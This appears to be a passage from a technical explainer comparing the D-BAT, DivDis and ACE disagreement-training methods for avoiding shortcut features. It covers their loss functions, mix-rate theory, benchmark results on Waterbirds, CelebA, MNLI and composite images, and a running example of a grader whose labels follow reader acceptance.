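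To approximate the right-hand side, D-BAT looks for a second model that fits the source labels and disagrees with h₁ as much as possible on the target data. Two changes turn this search into a training objective. The objective minimizes agreement instead of maximizing disagreement, and a weighted sum replaces the strict requirement that h₂ belong to *H\**:

min over h₂ of L_S(h₂) + α A_T(h₁, h₂).

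Here L_S is the loss on the source labels, A_T is the average agreement penalty on the target data, and α is its weight.

The bound can be very loose for a flexible network. Suppose h₁ labels answers by whether readers accept them, so it is wrong on 20 of the 100 hard questions. If the network can represent a function that fits every easy label and contradicts h₁ on all 100 hard questions, the upper bound on h₁'s errors on those questions is 100.

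### The agreement penalty

For a yes-or-no task, the penalty on a target case is

A = −log( p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ),

where p₁(1) is the probability that the first model gives to class 1, and so on. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that the models would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

Suppose both models give "the answer is right" a probability of 0.99 on one hard question. The chance that they give different answers is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198, and the penalty is −ln 0.0198, or about 3.92. If the second model instead gives "the answer is wrong" a probability of 0.99, the chance rises to 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802, and the penalty drops to about 0.02. As both models become certain of the same answer, the penalty grows without limit.

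When there are more than two classes, D-BAT takes the class that one of the models predicts, groups all the others as "not this class", and then applies the two-class formula.

The bound concerns how much the models' answers differ, but gradient descent cannot directly maximize a count of differing answers, because the count changes in jumps. The agreement penalty is a smooth substitute. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) studied whether optimizing such substitutes also optimizes the true objective, which combines disagreement on target data with agreement on source data. They call a substitute *Bayes consistent* if getting arbitrarily close to its best value guarantees getting arbitrarily close to the best value of the true objective. They proved that the substitutes in two related methods are inconsistent. They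 did not prove this for D-BAT, but they note that its loss has no formal guarantee of consistency. Their own substitute is consistent, and it found more disagreement than the earlier ones in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested. Those tests concerned bounds on a model's error, so they don't show that D-BAT would find better hypotheses with the new loss.

### Why D-BAT trains its models in sequence

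D-BAT first trains h₁ normally, with no reward for disagreement. It then fixes h₁ and trains h₂ from a new random start. In the basic version, each step uses one labeled source case and one unlabeled target case. Any further model would have to disagree with all the earlier ones.

Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training two models at once and found it unstable. On their own two-dimensional task, simultaneous training produced two diverse and relatively simple models, but their boundaries were more complex than those from sequential training, and neither model was the solution that ordinary training finds. Sequential training kept that simple solution and added a different one. They consider this important because nobody knows in advance whether the simplest feature is the shortcut. If it is the intended feature, an ensemble without it lacks the best hypothesis.

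DivDis trains all its heads together, which carries that risk but takes less computation. Its heads also share their earlier layers, so they can use only the features those layers keep. Pagliardini and colleagues raised a similar objection to the method of Teney and colleagues, which trains classifiers on top of a fixed shared network that may already have discarded a complex feature. The objection is weaker for DivDis because its penalty also trains the shared layers.

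### Independence against opposition

The table compares the two penalties on a yes-or-no task. The first hypothesis gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 on half of the target cases and 0.01 on the other half. The second is equally confident, except in the last row.

| Second hypothesis | DivDis: mutual information | D-BAT: average agreement penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on every case | 0.60 | 3.92 |
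| Same answer on a random half of the cases | 0 | 1.97 |
| Opposite answer on every case | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Undecided (0.5) on every case | 0 | 0.69 |

The values of 0.60 are below ln 2 because the hypotheses are not completely certain. In the last row, an undecided head gets the best possible score from DivDis, and it also satisfies the third term if the expected mix is 50–50. The DivDis target loss doesn't push a head towards confident predictions on hard cases, although the source loss rewards confidence on easy ones, and this may carry over. D-BAT's penalty falls when the second model confidently predicts the opposite answer.

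D-BAT's penalty is a sum over separate cases, so it works with batches of any size. DivDis instead penalizes mutual information, which describes a whole collection of cases, and the DivDis estimate is always zero for a batch of one. Pagliardini and colleagues argue that computing mutual information properly requires all or most of the target data, but Lee and colleagues estimate it from ordinary training batches.

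Pagliardini and colleagues also use the square to argue on theoretical grounds that mutual information is the wrong measure. They fix the first hypothesis as the horizontal line and draw target points only from the two quadrants without labels. The vertical line contradicts the horizontal one on all of these points, so it maximizes disagreement. But it also maximizes mutual information, so minimizing the DivDis penalty would select the diagonal instead, which splits each of the two quadrants in half.

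This calculation is correct, but it uses different target points from those of Lee and colleagues, who drew theirs from all four quadrants, where the horizontal and vertical lines are independent. With those points, D-BAT goes wrong rather than DivDis, because it trains the second line to contradict the first even in the labeled quadrants. Benoit and colleagues later proved that D-BAT recovers the vertical line at a mix rate of 1, and a sequentially trained version of DivDis recovers it at 0.5.

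### A proof that the second model changes features

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT leads to a different feature in a small setting. Each case has a color *C*, a shape *S* and a label *Y*, all either 0 or 1. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- In the source data, color, shape and label are always equal, and the two possible cases are equally common.
- The first model has learned to predict the label from color alone.
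- The target data contain the two remaining combinations, (*C* = 1, *S* = 0) and (*C* = 0, *S* = 1), equally often.

The second model that solves the D-BAT objective then predicts the label from shape alone. On the first target combination, the color model predicts 1, so the agreement penalty is lowest when the second model predicts 0. On the second combination, the color model predicts 0, so the second model should predict 1. In both cases, the second model's prediction equals *S*. The source labels determine its predictions on the other two combinations, and those labels also equal *S*.

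The result depends on having only two candidate features. Suppose size also matches the label in the source data, and the target data contain the six combinations in which color, shape and size are not all equal. The second model still minimizes the agreement penalty by contradicting color on every target case. But when color and shape are both 1 and size is 0, contradicting color also means contradicting shape. A second model that minimizes the penalty therefore matches shape on only four of the six combinations, and size on only four, so it has learned neither feature. In practice, a network might still learn shape or size because either is simpler than this mixture, but that would come from the network's inductive bias, not the penalty.

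### Benchmarks where the shortcut fits every label

Both teams tested their methods on images where the shortcut always matched the label in the source data, and Lee and colleagues also used text. As with Waterbirds, they removed every source case that broke the shortcut from two other datasets. Their unlabeled target data came from the original validation sets, where the shortcut does not always match the label. They trained two heads and used 16 target labels to choose between them.

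They report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup where a classifier does worst. In Waterbirds, the four groups combine two kinds of bird with two kinds of background. In the MNLI sentence pairs, the shortcut is that words such as "no" and "never" signal a contradiction. In the CelebA tasks, the classifier predicts one attribute of a face, and another attribute always matches it in the source data. Guessing would score 33.3% on MNLI and 50% on the other tasks.

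| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: kind of bird | Background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| MNLI: relation between sentences | Negation words | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |
| CelebA: mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA: attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA: wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
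| CelebA: heavy makeup | Big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |

DivDis did best on five of the six tasks, often by a wide margin. The comparison is uneven, because the other two methods saw no target images or sentences and were not designed for complete correlation. On the wavy-hair task, DivDis did worse than ordinary training, which was already fairly accurate. This suggests that hair was easier for the network to learn than cheekbones, so a second hypothesis could add little. Dropping the term that controls each head's mix of answers lowered worst-group accuracy by four to six points on four tasks, including Waterbirds (to 77.5%), and made almost no difference on the other two.

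Another test on Waterbirds separates the effect of training for disagreement from the effect of choosing a hypothesis afterward. An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Using target labels to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%, so most of DivDis's advantage must come from how it trains the heads. Lee and colleagues also tested their own version of Teney and colleagues' gradient penalty, which scored 33.4%. Their version had only two models, whereas Teney and colleagues used up to 96, and it did not use the unlabeled target images.

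Later experiments make the 82.4% look less dependable. Benoit and colleagues reran both methods on the same version of Waterbirds with a range of pretrained networks, and scored each method by the better of its two hypotheses. Even so, with each method's second-best network, worst-group accuracy was only 49.4% for DivDis and 57.1% for D-BAT.

Both teams also tested their methods on MNIST-CIFAR images, which pair a digit with a vehicle. Ordinary training scores 50% on these images, while DivDis reached over 75% and D-BAT reached 73.3%. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect an output, to see what the DivDis heads had learned. On labeled training images, one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, even though they gave the same answer.

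Lee and colleagues used the four-tile images from Teney and colleagues to test whether DivDis can separate more than two features. With four heads, the best accuracy was 99.4% on the digit, 75.1% on the house number, 66.1% on the clothing and 53.4% on the photograph, which is barely better than guessing. These results are similar to those of 8 or 16 separate models trained with the gradient penalty, but DivDis achieves them with a much smaller model. With two heads, accuracy on the house number fell to 66.5%. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the images, DivDis did about as well as before, while 16 models with the gradient penalty beat guessing only on the digit and, very slightly, on the clothing.

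### When the unlabeled cases come from elsewhere

Pagliardini and colleagues also tested D-BAT in a harder condition, where the unlabeled target data differ from the test data. For the images of digits and vehicles, they replaced the cars and trucks in the target images with frogs, cats and other categories. For colored digits, they trained on the digits 0 to 4 and used 5 to 9 in random colors as target data. In the table, "matching" means that the target data come from the same distribution as the test data. Each D-BAT figure is for whichever of two models was more accurate on labeled validation data.

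| Dataset | Ordinary, matching | D-BAT, matching | Ordinary, other | D-BAT, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 27.1% | 90.1% |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | – | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 80.3% | 88.8% |

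In the first three datasets, the shortcut is completely correlated with the label, and D-BAT clearly shifted the second model away from the shortcut in all of them. The other target data worked nearly as well as matching data for colored digits and clothing, but much less well for vehicles.

Pagliardini and colleagues describe a weakness that could explain the poor result on vehicles. A network may be able to disagree with h₁ without learning any new feature of the labeled cases, by detecting whether a case comes from the source or the target data and contradicting h₁ only on target cases. If that is easier than learning to tell cars from trucks, the penalty encourages this shortcut instead. The shortcut was available when the target images contained frogs, because frogs are easy to distinguish from vehicles.

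The same problem can arise with the grader. If hard questions are visibly longer or more technical than easy ones, a second grader could judge by reader acceptance on easy questions and against it on hard ones. It would fit all the labels and get the lowest possible agreement penalty, but it would be wrong on the 80 hard questions where reader acceptance gives the correct verdict.

Lowering α reduces the reward for this trick. Pagliardini and colleagues used values from 1 down to 0.000001. They used smaller values for larger networks, which can more easily disagree without changing how they classify source cases. They also needed smaller values when the target data resembled the source data, because too strong a penalty can force the second model to contradict correct answers.

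They also tried to do without a separate target dataset. In two dimensions, they could start from labeled points and search nearby for points where the two models would disagree most. This does not work for deep networks on images, because a tiny change to an image is usually enough to flip the network's answer, whatever features it uses.

### Hospitals, X-rays and faces

Real-world data seldom have one known shortcut that fits every label, and results on them are more mixed. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumors in images from a new hospital. Lee and colleagues trained on 455,954 labeled images and used unlabeled images from a hospital outside the training set. DivDis scored 90.4%. Of five other methods that use unlabeled data, NoisyStudent did best at 86.7%, and the other four scored between 67.7% and 77.9%.

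D-BAT reached 93.1% with unlabeled images from the test hospital and 88.8% with images from a different hospital. The 88.8% is the fairer figure to compare with DivDis's 90.4%, because both results used the benchmark's validation images.

Disagreement may not have caused all of D-BAT's improvement. The best value of α, the weight on the disagreement term, was 0.000001 on Camelyon17. At that weight, two models that agree with 99% confidence add only about 0.000004 to the loss. This is a weak penalty for agreeing, though it could still matter late in training, when the source loss is also close to zero.

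On Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in four visual styles, D-BAT's gain was within the noise. Averaging the two models helped slightly more than using one, with 52.7% for D-BAT and 52.0% for an ordinary ensemble. The Waterbirds result in the table is for the original dataset, where the correlation is incomplete. It is also ordinary test accuracy, so it is not comparable with DivDis's 82.4%.

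DivDis had a small effect on chest X-rays, where the shortcut arose naturally. Among patients with a collapsed lung who did not yet have a drain, it raised the AUROC from 0.717 to 0.737. For patients with a drain, the AUROC was almost unchanged (0.904 before and 0.902 after). Lee and colleagues had selected the unlabeled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which requires someone to know about the drain and mark which images show it.

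DivDis did worst on the original CelebA benchmark, where some source cases break the shortcut. When the researchers tuned each method's settings for worst-group accuracy, DivDis reached 55.0% on that measure and JTT reached 81.1%. On the original Waterbirds, DivDis reached 85.6% and JTT 86.7%. When the researchers tuned only for average accuracy, JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA dropped to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%, which Lee and colleagues present as evidence that DivDis is easier to tune. They also found that the settings with the best accuracy on held-out source data tended to have the best worst-group accuracy on target data, so a developer could choose λ₁ and λ₂ without target labels. Still, 55.0% is a poor score on a yes-or-no question. Unlike DivDis, JTT gives extra weight to source cases that a first model gets wrong, and when such cases exist, they have real labels that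 contradict the shortcut.

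## How much disagreement should the training demand?

The DivDis and D-BAT penalties are each lowest at a particular amount of disagreement, which may not match how often the shortcut and the intended rule differ on the target data. If the rules differ less often than this amount, two hypotheses can lower the penalty by contradicting each other on cases where the rules agree, so at least one hypothesis is wrong on those cases.

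The grader's 100 hard questions show how large this problem can be. When half of the answers are correct, two hypotheses that exactly follow correctness and reader acceptance still have a DivDis penalty of 0.19. If they are 99% confident in every verdict, their average D-BAT penalty is

0.8 × 3.92 + 0.2 × 0.02 ≈ 3.14.

Both penalties would fall if the hypothesis that follows correctness became less accurate. To bring the DivDis penalty to zero, that hypothesis would have to contradict reader acceptance on 50 questions. Even if these included all 20 on which the rules differ, it would be wrong on the other 30, for an accuracy of 70%. The D-BAT penalty is lowest when the hypothesis contradicts reader acceptance on all 100 questions, for an accuracy of 20%. Reader acceptance scores 80%, so each penalty alone favors a second hypothesis that is less accurate than reader acceptance. Training on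 the source labels counteracts this only to the extent that the network treats hard questions like easy ones.

Daniels and colleagues describe the mismatch in terms of *proper* losses. A loss is proper if the true pair of rules attains its lowest possible value. For yes-or-no tasks, they prove that the D-BAT penalty is proper only at a mix rate of 1. The DivDis penalty is proper only at the rate at which two independent rules would disagree:

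r\* = p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of target cases on which each rule gives the answer "yes".

If both shares are one half, r\* is 0.5, the figure usually associated with DivDis, but it can be quite different when the classes are uneven. If each rule approved only ten of the 100 hard answers, r\* would be 0.18, close to the grader's actual mix rate of 0.2. A developer who doesn't know how often the rules differ therefore can't tell whether DivDis suits the task, even with a good estimate of the class balance.

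### What happens to the second line

Benoit and colleagues worked out the consequences on the square from the DivDis paper, again with the vertical line as the intended rule. They assume the first hypothesis is the horizontal line and allow only straight lines through the center. At a mix rate of 1, all the unlabeled points lie in the two quadrants without labels. They lower the rate by adding unlabeled points from the labeled quadrants, starting next to the vertical line, until the points cover the whole square at a rate of 0.5.

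For the sequential version of DivDis, their Proposition 1 gives the second line exactly. At a mix rate *m* between 0.5 and 1, its angle from the vertical is

arctan(2 − 1/m).

At *m* = 0.5 the angle is zero, so the method recovers the intended rule. At 0.75 the line tilts by 34 degrees and misclassifies 17% of the square. At 1 the line is the diagonal, which misclassifies 25%. The line fits every source label in all three cases, so accuracy on source data would not reveal the errors. Benoit and colleagues offer no proof for the original DivDis, which trains its heads together, but in their experiments DivDis also found the vertical line at 0.5 and missed it at 1.

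D-BAT recovers the vertical line at a mix rate of 1, but at 0.5, according to the proposition, its solution is the horizontal line with its answers reversed. This is strange because that line gets every source label wrong, and D-BAT is supposed to look for hypotheses that fit those labels.

The proof of this result assumes that every hypothesis gives each answer a probability of exactly 0 or 1. If the second hypothesis then agrees with the first on even one target point, the agreement penalty is −log 0, which is infinite. Half of the target points lie in the labeled quadrants, where fitting the labels means agreeing with the first hypothesis. Benoit and colleagues conclude that the reversed line has the lower total loss, whatever the source loss and whatever the penalty's weight α. But with the usual cross-entropy loss, the reversed line's source loss would also be infinite, because its answers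 on the labeled data are certain and wrong. The argument needs a source loss that stays finite, such as the error rate.

When probabilities can fall between 0 and 1, α matters. Suppose the first hypothesis is certain and the second can choose its probabilities freely in each quadrant. In the labeled quadrants, the second hypothesis gives the source label a probability *p* that minimizes

−ln p − (α/2) ln(1 − p).

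The factor of one half appears because only half of the target points lie there. The minimum is at *p* = 2/(2 + α), so the hypothesis predicts the source label as long as α is below 2. At α = 5, which Benoit and colleagues used for D-BAT on images, *p* is 0.29 and the hypothesis predicts the opposite label. Pagliardini and colleagues never used a value above 1, so the reversed line is probably the result of a very strong penalty. However, Benoit and colleagues did see the conflict in practice. When they replaced the straight lines with a small neural network, D-BAT misclassified training points at mix rates of 0.5 and 0.75, while sequential DivDis did not.

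### Drops of up to 30 points on composite images

Benoit and colleagues then varied the mix rate of the unlabeled images in MNIST-CIFAR, where each image joins a digit to a vehicle. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, and measured the best hypothesis's accuracy on test images that paired digits and vehicles at random. D-BAT did best when all the unlabeled images broke the training pattern, and DivDis did best when half of them did. Each method lost up to 30 points of accuracy at other mix rates. As the mix rate approached 0, all methods approached chance accuracy, because the digit and the vehicle indicated the same label on nearly every unlabeled image. The results were similar for images that paired digits with clothing.

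A lighter penalty did not solve the problem. Benoit and colleagues tried several values of α and chose the best one for each mix rate with labeled validation images, which a developer would not normally have. Each method still did best at the same mix rate as before, and larger values of α generally gave better accuracy. Training more hypotheses didn't make up for the mismatch either.

The effect was much smaller on photographs of faces. In this version of CelebA, hair color is the intended feature, and gender matches it completely in the source data. The table gives average test accuracy.

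| Mix rate of unlabeled faces | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6 ± 0.3% | 84.8 ± 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 82.8 ± 0.2% | 86.1 ± 0.1% |
| 0 | 74.6 ± 0.6% | 73.2 ± 0.4% |

Each method did best at its predicted rate, but moving to the other method's rate lowered its score by less than two points. Sequential DivDis even matched D-BAT at a mix rate of 1. Uneven classes may partly explain this. Daniels and colleagues calculate that the DivDis penalty is proper at 0.96 in their version of this dataset at a mix rate of 1. One kind of disputed face is 49 times as common as the other in that version, so two rules that always disagree are almost independent.

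Benoit and colleagues suggest either blending the two penalties according to an estimate of the mix rate or collecting unlabeled data with a suitable rate. Either way, the developer needs a fairly good idea of the rate beforehand.

### ACE selects the cases to dispute

ACE, which Daniels and colleagues published in September 2025, needs only a lower bound on the mix rate. Its heads must disagree on at least that share of the target cases, and the remaining cases don't affect the loss.

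The method first divides possible disagreements into *disagreement groups*. Two yes-or-no heads can disagree in two ways: the first head can answer "no" and the second "yes", or the reverse. The developer sets a lower bound for each group. With the grader's 100 hard questions and a total bound of 0.1, each group gets 0.05, or five questions. A training step then works as follows:

1. Compute each head's ordinary loss on a batch of labeled source cases.
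2. For each target case in another batch, compute how probable each kind of disagreement is under the heads' current predictions.
3. In each group, select the *k* cases where that disagreement is most probable. The number *k* is the batch size times the group's bound, rounded down.
4. Treat the disagreement as if it were the correct pair of labels for those cases, and train both heads towards it.
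5. Give the remaining target cases no loss at all.

The invented labels in the fourth step are *pseudo-labels*, a standard tool in self-training, where a model learns from its own predictions. Written out for two heads, the target loss for a case is

−m⁰¹ [ln p₁(0) + ln p₂(1)] − m¹⁰ [ln p₁(1) + ln p₂(0)].

Here p₁(0) is the probability that the first head gives to "no", and the other probabilities are written the same way. The value of m⁰¹ is 1 if the case is among the top *k* for "no, then yes" and 0 otherwise, and m¹⁰ is defined the same way for the opposite disagreement.

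In the grader's case, the first head might approve five persuasive but dubious answers that the second rejects, while the second might approve five sound but unconvincing answers that the first rejects. The loss pushes both heads to be confident in their verdicts on these ten answers. On the other 90 questions, the heads can agree or disagree without penalty.

Pseudo-labels can also reinforce mistakes. Early in training the heads have barely separated, so their ranking of the cases means little, but the loss would still make them confident about the top-ranked cases. Daniels and colleagues therefore start the bound at zero and raise it in equal steps after each epoch (one pass through the training data). When they removed this schedule, ACE with a bound of 0.5 did substantially worse on target data with low mix rates, while ACE with a bound of 0.1 did only slightly worse.

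Separate bounds cause trouble when most disagreement is in one direction. In the face dataset at its usual mix rate of 0.5, the rarer kind of disagreement covers only 1% of the target images. Splitting a total bound of 0.1 evenly would require 5%, so the heads would have to produce that kind of disagreement on other images too. For such data, Daniels and colleagues use a *group-aggregated* variant, which sets one bound on disagreement as a whole. It did better on their three datasets with uneven classes, while separate bounds did better on the three balanced ones. The choice had a large effect on the results, and a developer may not know which kind of task they have. If they know that only one direction is possible, they can drop the other group from the loss, as Daniels and colleagues did in a later test on measurement tampering.

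### When the loss favors the right pair

Daniels and colleagues prove that the ACE loss is proper if and only if no group's lower bound exceeds the group's true share of the target data. Suppose the heads follow the two true rules with certainty. If each group contains at least *k* cases, the top *k* are all real disagreements and the loss is zero. If a group contains fewer than *k*, the top *k* must include a case on which the rules do not disagree in that way, so the true rules incur a loss.

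The next table shows what the loss for the correct pair of rules would be on 100 questions if each rule approved half of the answers. The DivDis column assumes 100% confidence in each verdict, and the other columns assume 99%. The ACE columns give the average loss per selected question. The scales differ, so only the changes within each column matter.

| Mix rate | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE, bound 0.1 | ACE, bound 0.5 |
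|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 3.53 | 0.02 | 3.70 |
| 0.2 (the grader) | 0.19 | 3.14 | 0.02 | 2.78 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A proper loss can have many other minima, so a low bound is less safe than it looks in this table. As Daniels and colleagues point out, ordinary training on the source labels is also proper in this sense, and it doesn't find the second rule. With a bound of 0.1, the grader's second head can satisfy the ACE loss by departing from reader acceptance on any five questions in each direction. The head is right on 90 questions if all ten are real disagreements and on 70 if none are. The loss is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on which disagreements are easiest for the network to learn and on whether it extends them to the questions that don't affect the loss. A higher bound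 reduces this dependence, as long as it stays below the true rate.

The proof also ranks the whole target set at once, whereas training ranks cases within a batch. Daniels and colleagues used 64 target cases per batch for images and text. At that size, a bound of 0.1 requires three disagreements in each direction. If batches are drawn at random from a large pool with the grader's proportions, about 4% contain fewer than three in a given direction. A bound of exactly 0.2 satisfies the condition in the proof but requires six, and 37% of batches contain fewer than that. It would therefore be wise to set the bound somewhat below the estimated rate.

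### Tests at five mix rates

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with DivDis and D-BAT on six datasets with complete correlation: a version of the square with points clustered in each quadrant, digits paired with clothing, digits paired with vehicles, Waterbirds, the CelebA faces and the MNLI sentence pairs. They reduced MNLI to two classes, contradiction and everything else. For each dataset, they built target data with mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and ran each method with three seeds. They trained two hypotheses in each run and measured how well these matched the two rules, relative to ordinary training.

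The results mostly followed the theory. ACE did better than the other methods when its bound was below the true mix rate but fairly close to it, and DivDis and D-BAT lost accuracy as the mix rate moved away from the one that suits their losses. It is harder to explain why, on the three realistic datasets (Waterbirds, CelebA and MNLI), ACE with a bound of 0.5 had roughly the best worst-group accuracy at every mix rate, including those where the bound was too high. This may be because the bound rises during training, so early stopping can keep a version of the network from before the bound passed the true rate.

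On Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis learned the intended rule more accurately than the shortcut, although both fit the source labels equally well and ordinary training tends to produce the shortcut. This result is unexplained. It would help someone who wants only the intended rule, but Daniels and colleagues scored the methods on finding both.

The comparison favored some methods over others. The researchers chose the weight of each disagreement loss without target labels, which is realistic, but they chose it at each dataset's usual mix rate, typically near 0.5. They also trained each D-BAT model for half the epochs with half the batch size, because D-BAT trains two separate networks in turn. They chose between separate and aggregated bounds based on whether a dataset's classes were balanced.

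Some of the authors also have a commercial interest in ACE. Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong founded Aligned AI, an Oxford startup that partly funded the work. Kahn (2023) reported in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI* that the company had a patent pending on ACE, short for "algorithm for concept extraction", and had raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million. The company was then promoting a result on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. Agents tend to learn to go right and ignore the coin when it is elsewhere. An agent trained with ACE, which needed 50 examples with the coin in other places, got the coin 72% of the time. The best earlier system got it 59% of the time, only about four points above random play.

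### When some source cases break the shortcut

Daniels and colleagues also tested the methods on the original Waterbirds, where the correlation is incomplete. They trained both hypotheses on the bird labels and did not raise ACE's bound gradually. The first two columns of results give average accuracy at recognizing the bird and the background, and the last gives worst-group accuracy for the bird.

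| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9% | 63.1 ± 2.9% | 51.1 ± 10.2% |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4% | 68.7 ± 1.5% | 33.1 ± 23.4% |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2% | 72.9 ± 1.3% | 67.7 ± 8.1% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3% | 74.0 ± 3.6% | 53.9 ± 12.8% |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4% | 90.7 ± 1.1% | 70.9 ± 2.3% |

With a bound of 0.5, ACE recovered the background far more accurately than DivDis. Its 3.2-point lead in worst-group accuracy is much less convincing, because the DivDis result has a standard deviation of 8.1 points. Both methods' worst-group accuracies are also well below the 85.6% that Lee and colleagues reported for DivDis on the original Waterbirds when they tuned it for worst-group accuracy. With a bound of 0.1, ACE barely improved worst-group accuracy over ordinary training, so a low bound can lose most of the benefit.

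D-BAT did worse than ordinary training at recognizing birds, and its results varied widely. Daniels and colleagues had already changed how they chose its settings, because their usual criterion gave extremely poor results. When they trained one hypothesis on background labels instead, D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose to 89.6 ± 0.8%. They suggest that its first model then learned the background more cleanly, which gave the second a clearer rule to contradict. ACE with a bound of 0.5 reached 75.6 ± 7.0% in the worst group under the same conditions, and DivDis 66.9 ± 3.2%. But labeling the backgrounds requires knowing the shortcut, and these methods are mainly meant to find shortcuts that nobody has identified.

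### Estimating the mix rate from the loss

A developer who has no estimate of the mix rate could try several bounds and pick the highest one before the loss on held-out data jumps. ACE averages its target loss over the cases it selects, so the loss should stay about the same as the bound increases, until the bound passes the true rate. The loss then rises because the heads have to disagree on cases where the rules agree. For the grader, heads that apply the correct pair of rules with 99% confidence have a loss of 0.02 per selected question at bounds of 0.1 and 0.2, but 1.55 at a bound of 0.3.

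Daniels and colleagues tried this on their four image datasets, varying both the total bound and the bound for the smaller disagreement group. The held-out loss gave a very strong signal on the two sets of composite images and a moderate one on Waterbirds and CelebA. To choose the bounds from this signal, they set a threshold of 20% for how much worse the loss could get, which they describe in one place as a percentile and in another as a share of the loss's range. They admit that the threshold was ad hoc and that they knew the true mix rates and the test accuracy when they chose it. Someone using the method on unlabeled hard cases would have neither, and the experiment doesn't test whether the same threshold works on other datasets. The procedure also takes many training runs.

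The same held-out loss can help choose other settings. It combines the loss on labeled source cases with the disagreement loss on unlabeled target cases. For ACE, it predicted test accuracy almost perfectly, but for DivDis and D-BAT it predicted accuracy well only when the mix rate suited the method. The source loss alone was misleading for ACE, because higher source loss tended to go with better test accuracy, and it was unrelated to accuracy for DivDis. Lee and colleagues had recommended choosing DivDis settings by performance on source data. Daniels and colleagues argue that this can't be expected to work under complete correlation, because the shortcut alone fits the source data perfectly.

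A low held-out loss shows that the heads have learned a consistent way to disagree, but not that they disagree about the right thing. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that hypotheses can separate on unrelated features while still fitting the source labels. As with D-BAT, the grader's second head could contradict reader acceptance based on a question's length. This rule carries over to new questions, so if half of the hard questions were much longer than any easy one, the held-out loss could stay low for any bound up to about 0.5. The developers would then conclude that the rules differ on half of the hard questions, when they actually differ on a fifth.

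## Will any of the hypotheses be the intended one?

Training with disagreement penalties favors any hypotheses that fit the easy labels and differ often enough on the hard cases, whether or not one of them follows the rule the developers intend. If none does, the developers can only use extra labels to pick the least bad one. Benoit and colleagues therefore call diversification the most critical stage, and their experiments assume that someone will always choose the best hypothesis available.

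Pagliardini and colleagues spread their hypotheses as far apart as possible among the functions that fit the source labels, hoping that one will be close to the intended rule, whichever function that is. This is feasible for straight lines in the square, where 20 DivDis heads spanned all the lines that fit. But a flexible network can fit every source label and still answer *n* yes-or-no target cases in any of 2^*n* ways. The grader's 100 hard questions have about 1.3 × 10^30 possible lists of verdicts, and each hypothesis agrees with only about 2 × 10^13 of them on at least 90 questions. To be sure that some hypothesis got at least 90 questions right, the developers would need at least 6 × 10^16 hypotheses. Even if they already had the right verdicts on the 80 shared questions, they would need nearly 5,000 to be sure that one got at least 18 of the other 20 right.

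### Diverse hypotheses that are all at chance

Training many diverse hypotheses doesn't guarantee that any of them beats guessing. Benoit and colleagues state in Proposition 2 that for *N* yes-or-no target cases, there are 2*N* − 1 hypotheses such that any two agree on at most half of the cases and none is right on more than half.

Four cases are enough to see why. Write 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and take these eight lists of answers:

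- 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001
- their opposites: 0000, 0101, 0011 and 0110

Any two lists in the first row agree on exactly two cases. For example, 1010 and 1100 agree on the first and last. Replacing one of the two lists with its opposite swaps agreements and disagreements, so they still agree on two cases. A list and its opposite agree on no cases. Therefore, no two of the eight lists agree on more than two cases. If 1111 is correct, 0000 gets every case wrong and the other six lists get exactly two right, so none of these seven mutually diverse hypotheses beats chance.

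The same construction works whatever the correct answers are. If they are 1011, reversing the second answer in all eight lists turns 1111 into 1011 without changing how often any two lists agree. To get from four cases to eight, each list is written twice in a row, and also once followed by its opposite. This produces 16 lists, any two of which agree on at most four cases, and the doubling can continue indefinitely. Coding theorists call the result a Hadamard code. The proposition is stated for any number of cases, but such codes exist only for some sizes, and the proposition fails for three cases. It holds for 100, so the grader's developers could have 199 diverse hypotheses and none with more than 50 correct verdicts.

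These hypotheses can also avoid the penalties entirely. Suppose the correct answers to four cases are 1001, where 1 means "yes". The lists 1010 and 1100 are statistically independent and each is half 1s, so DivDis would assign them no penalty. D-BAT would assign none to 1010 and 0101, which always disagree. Each of the three lists is right on only two of the four cases.

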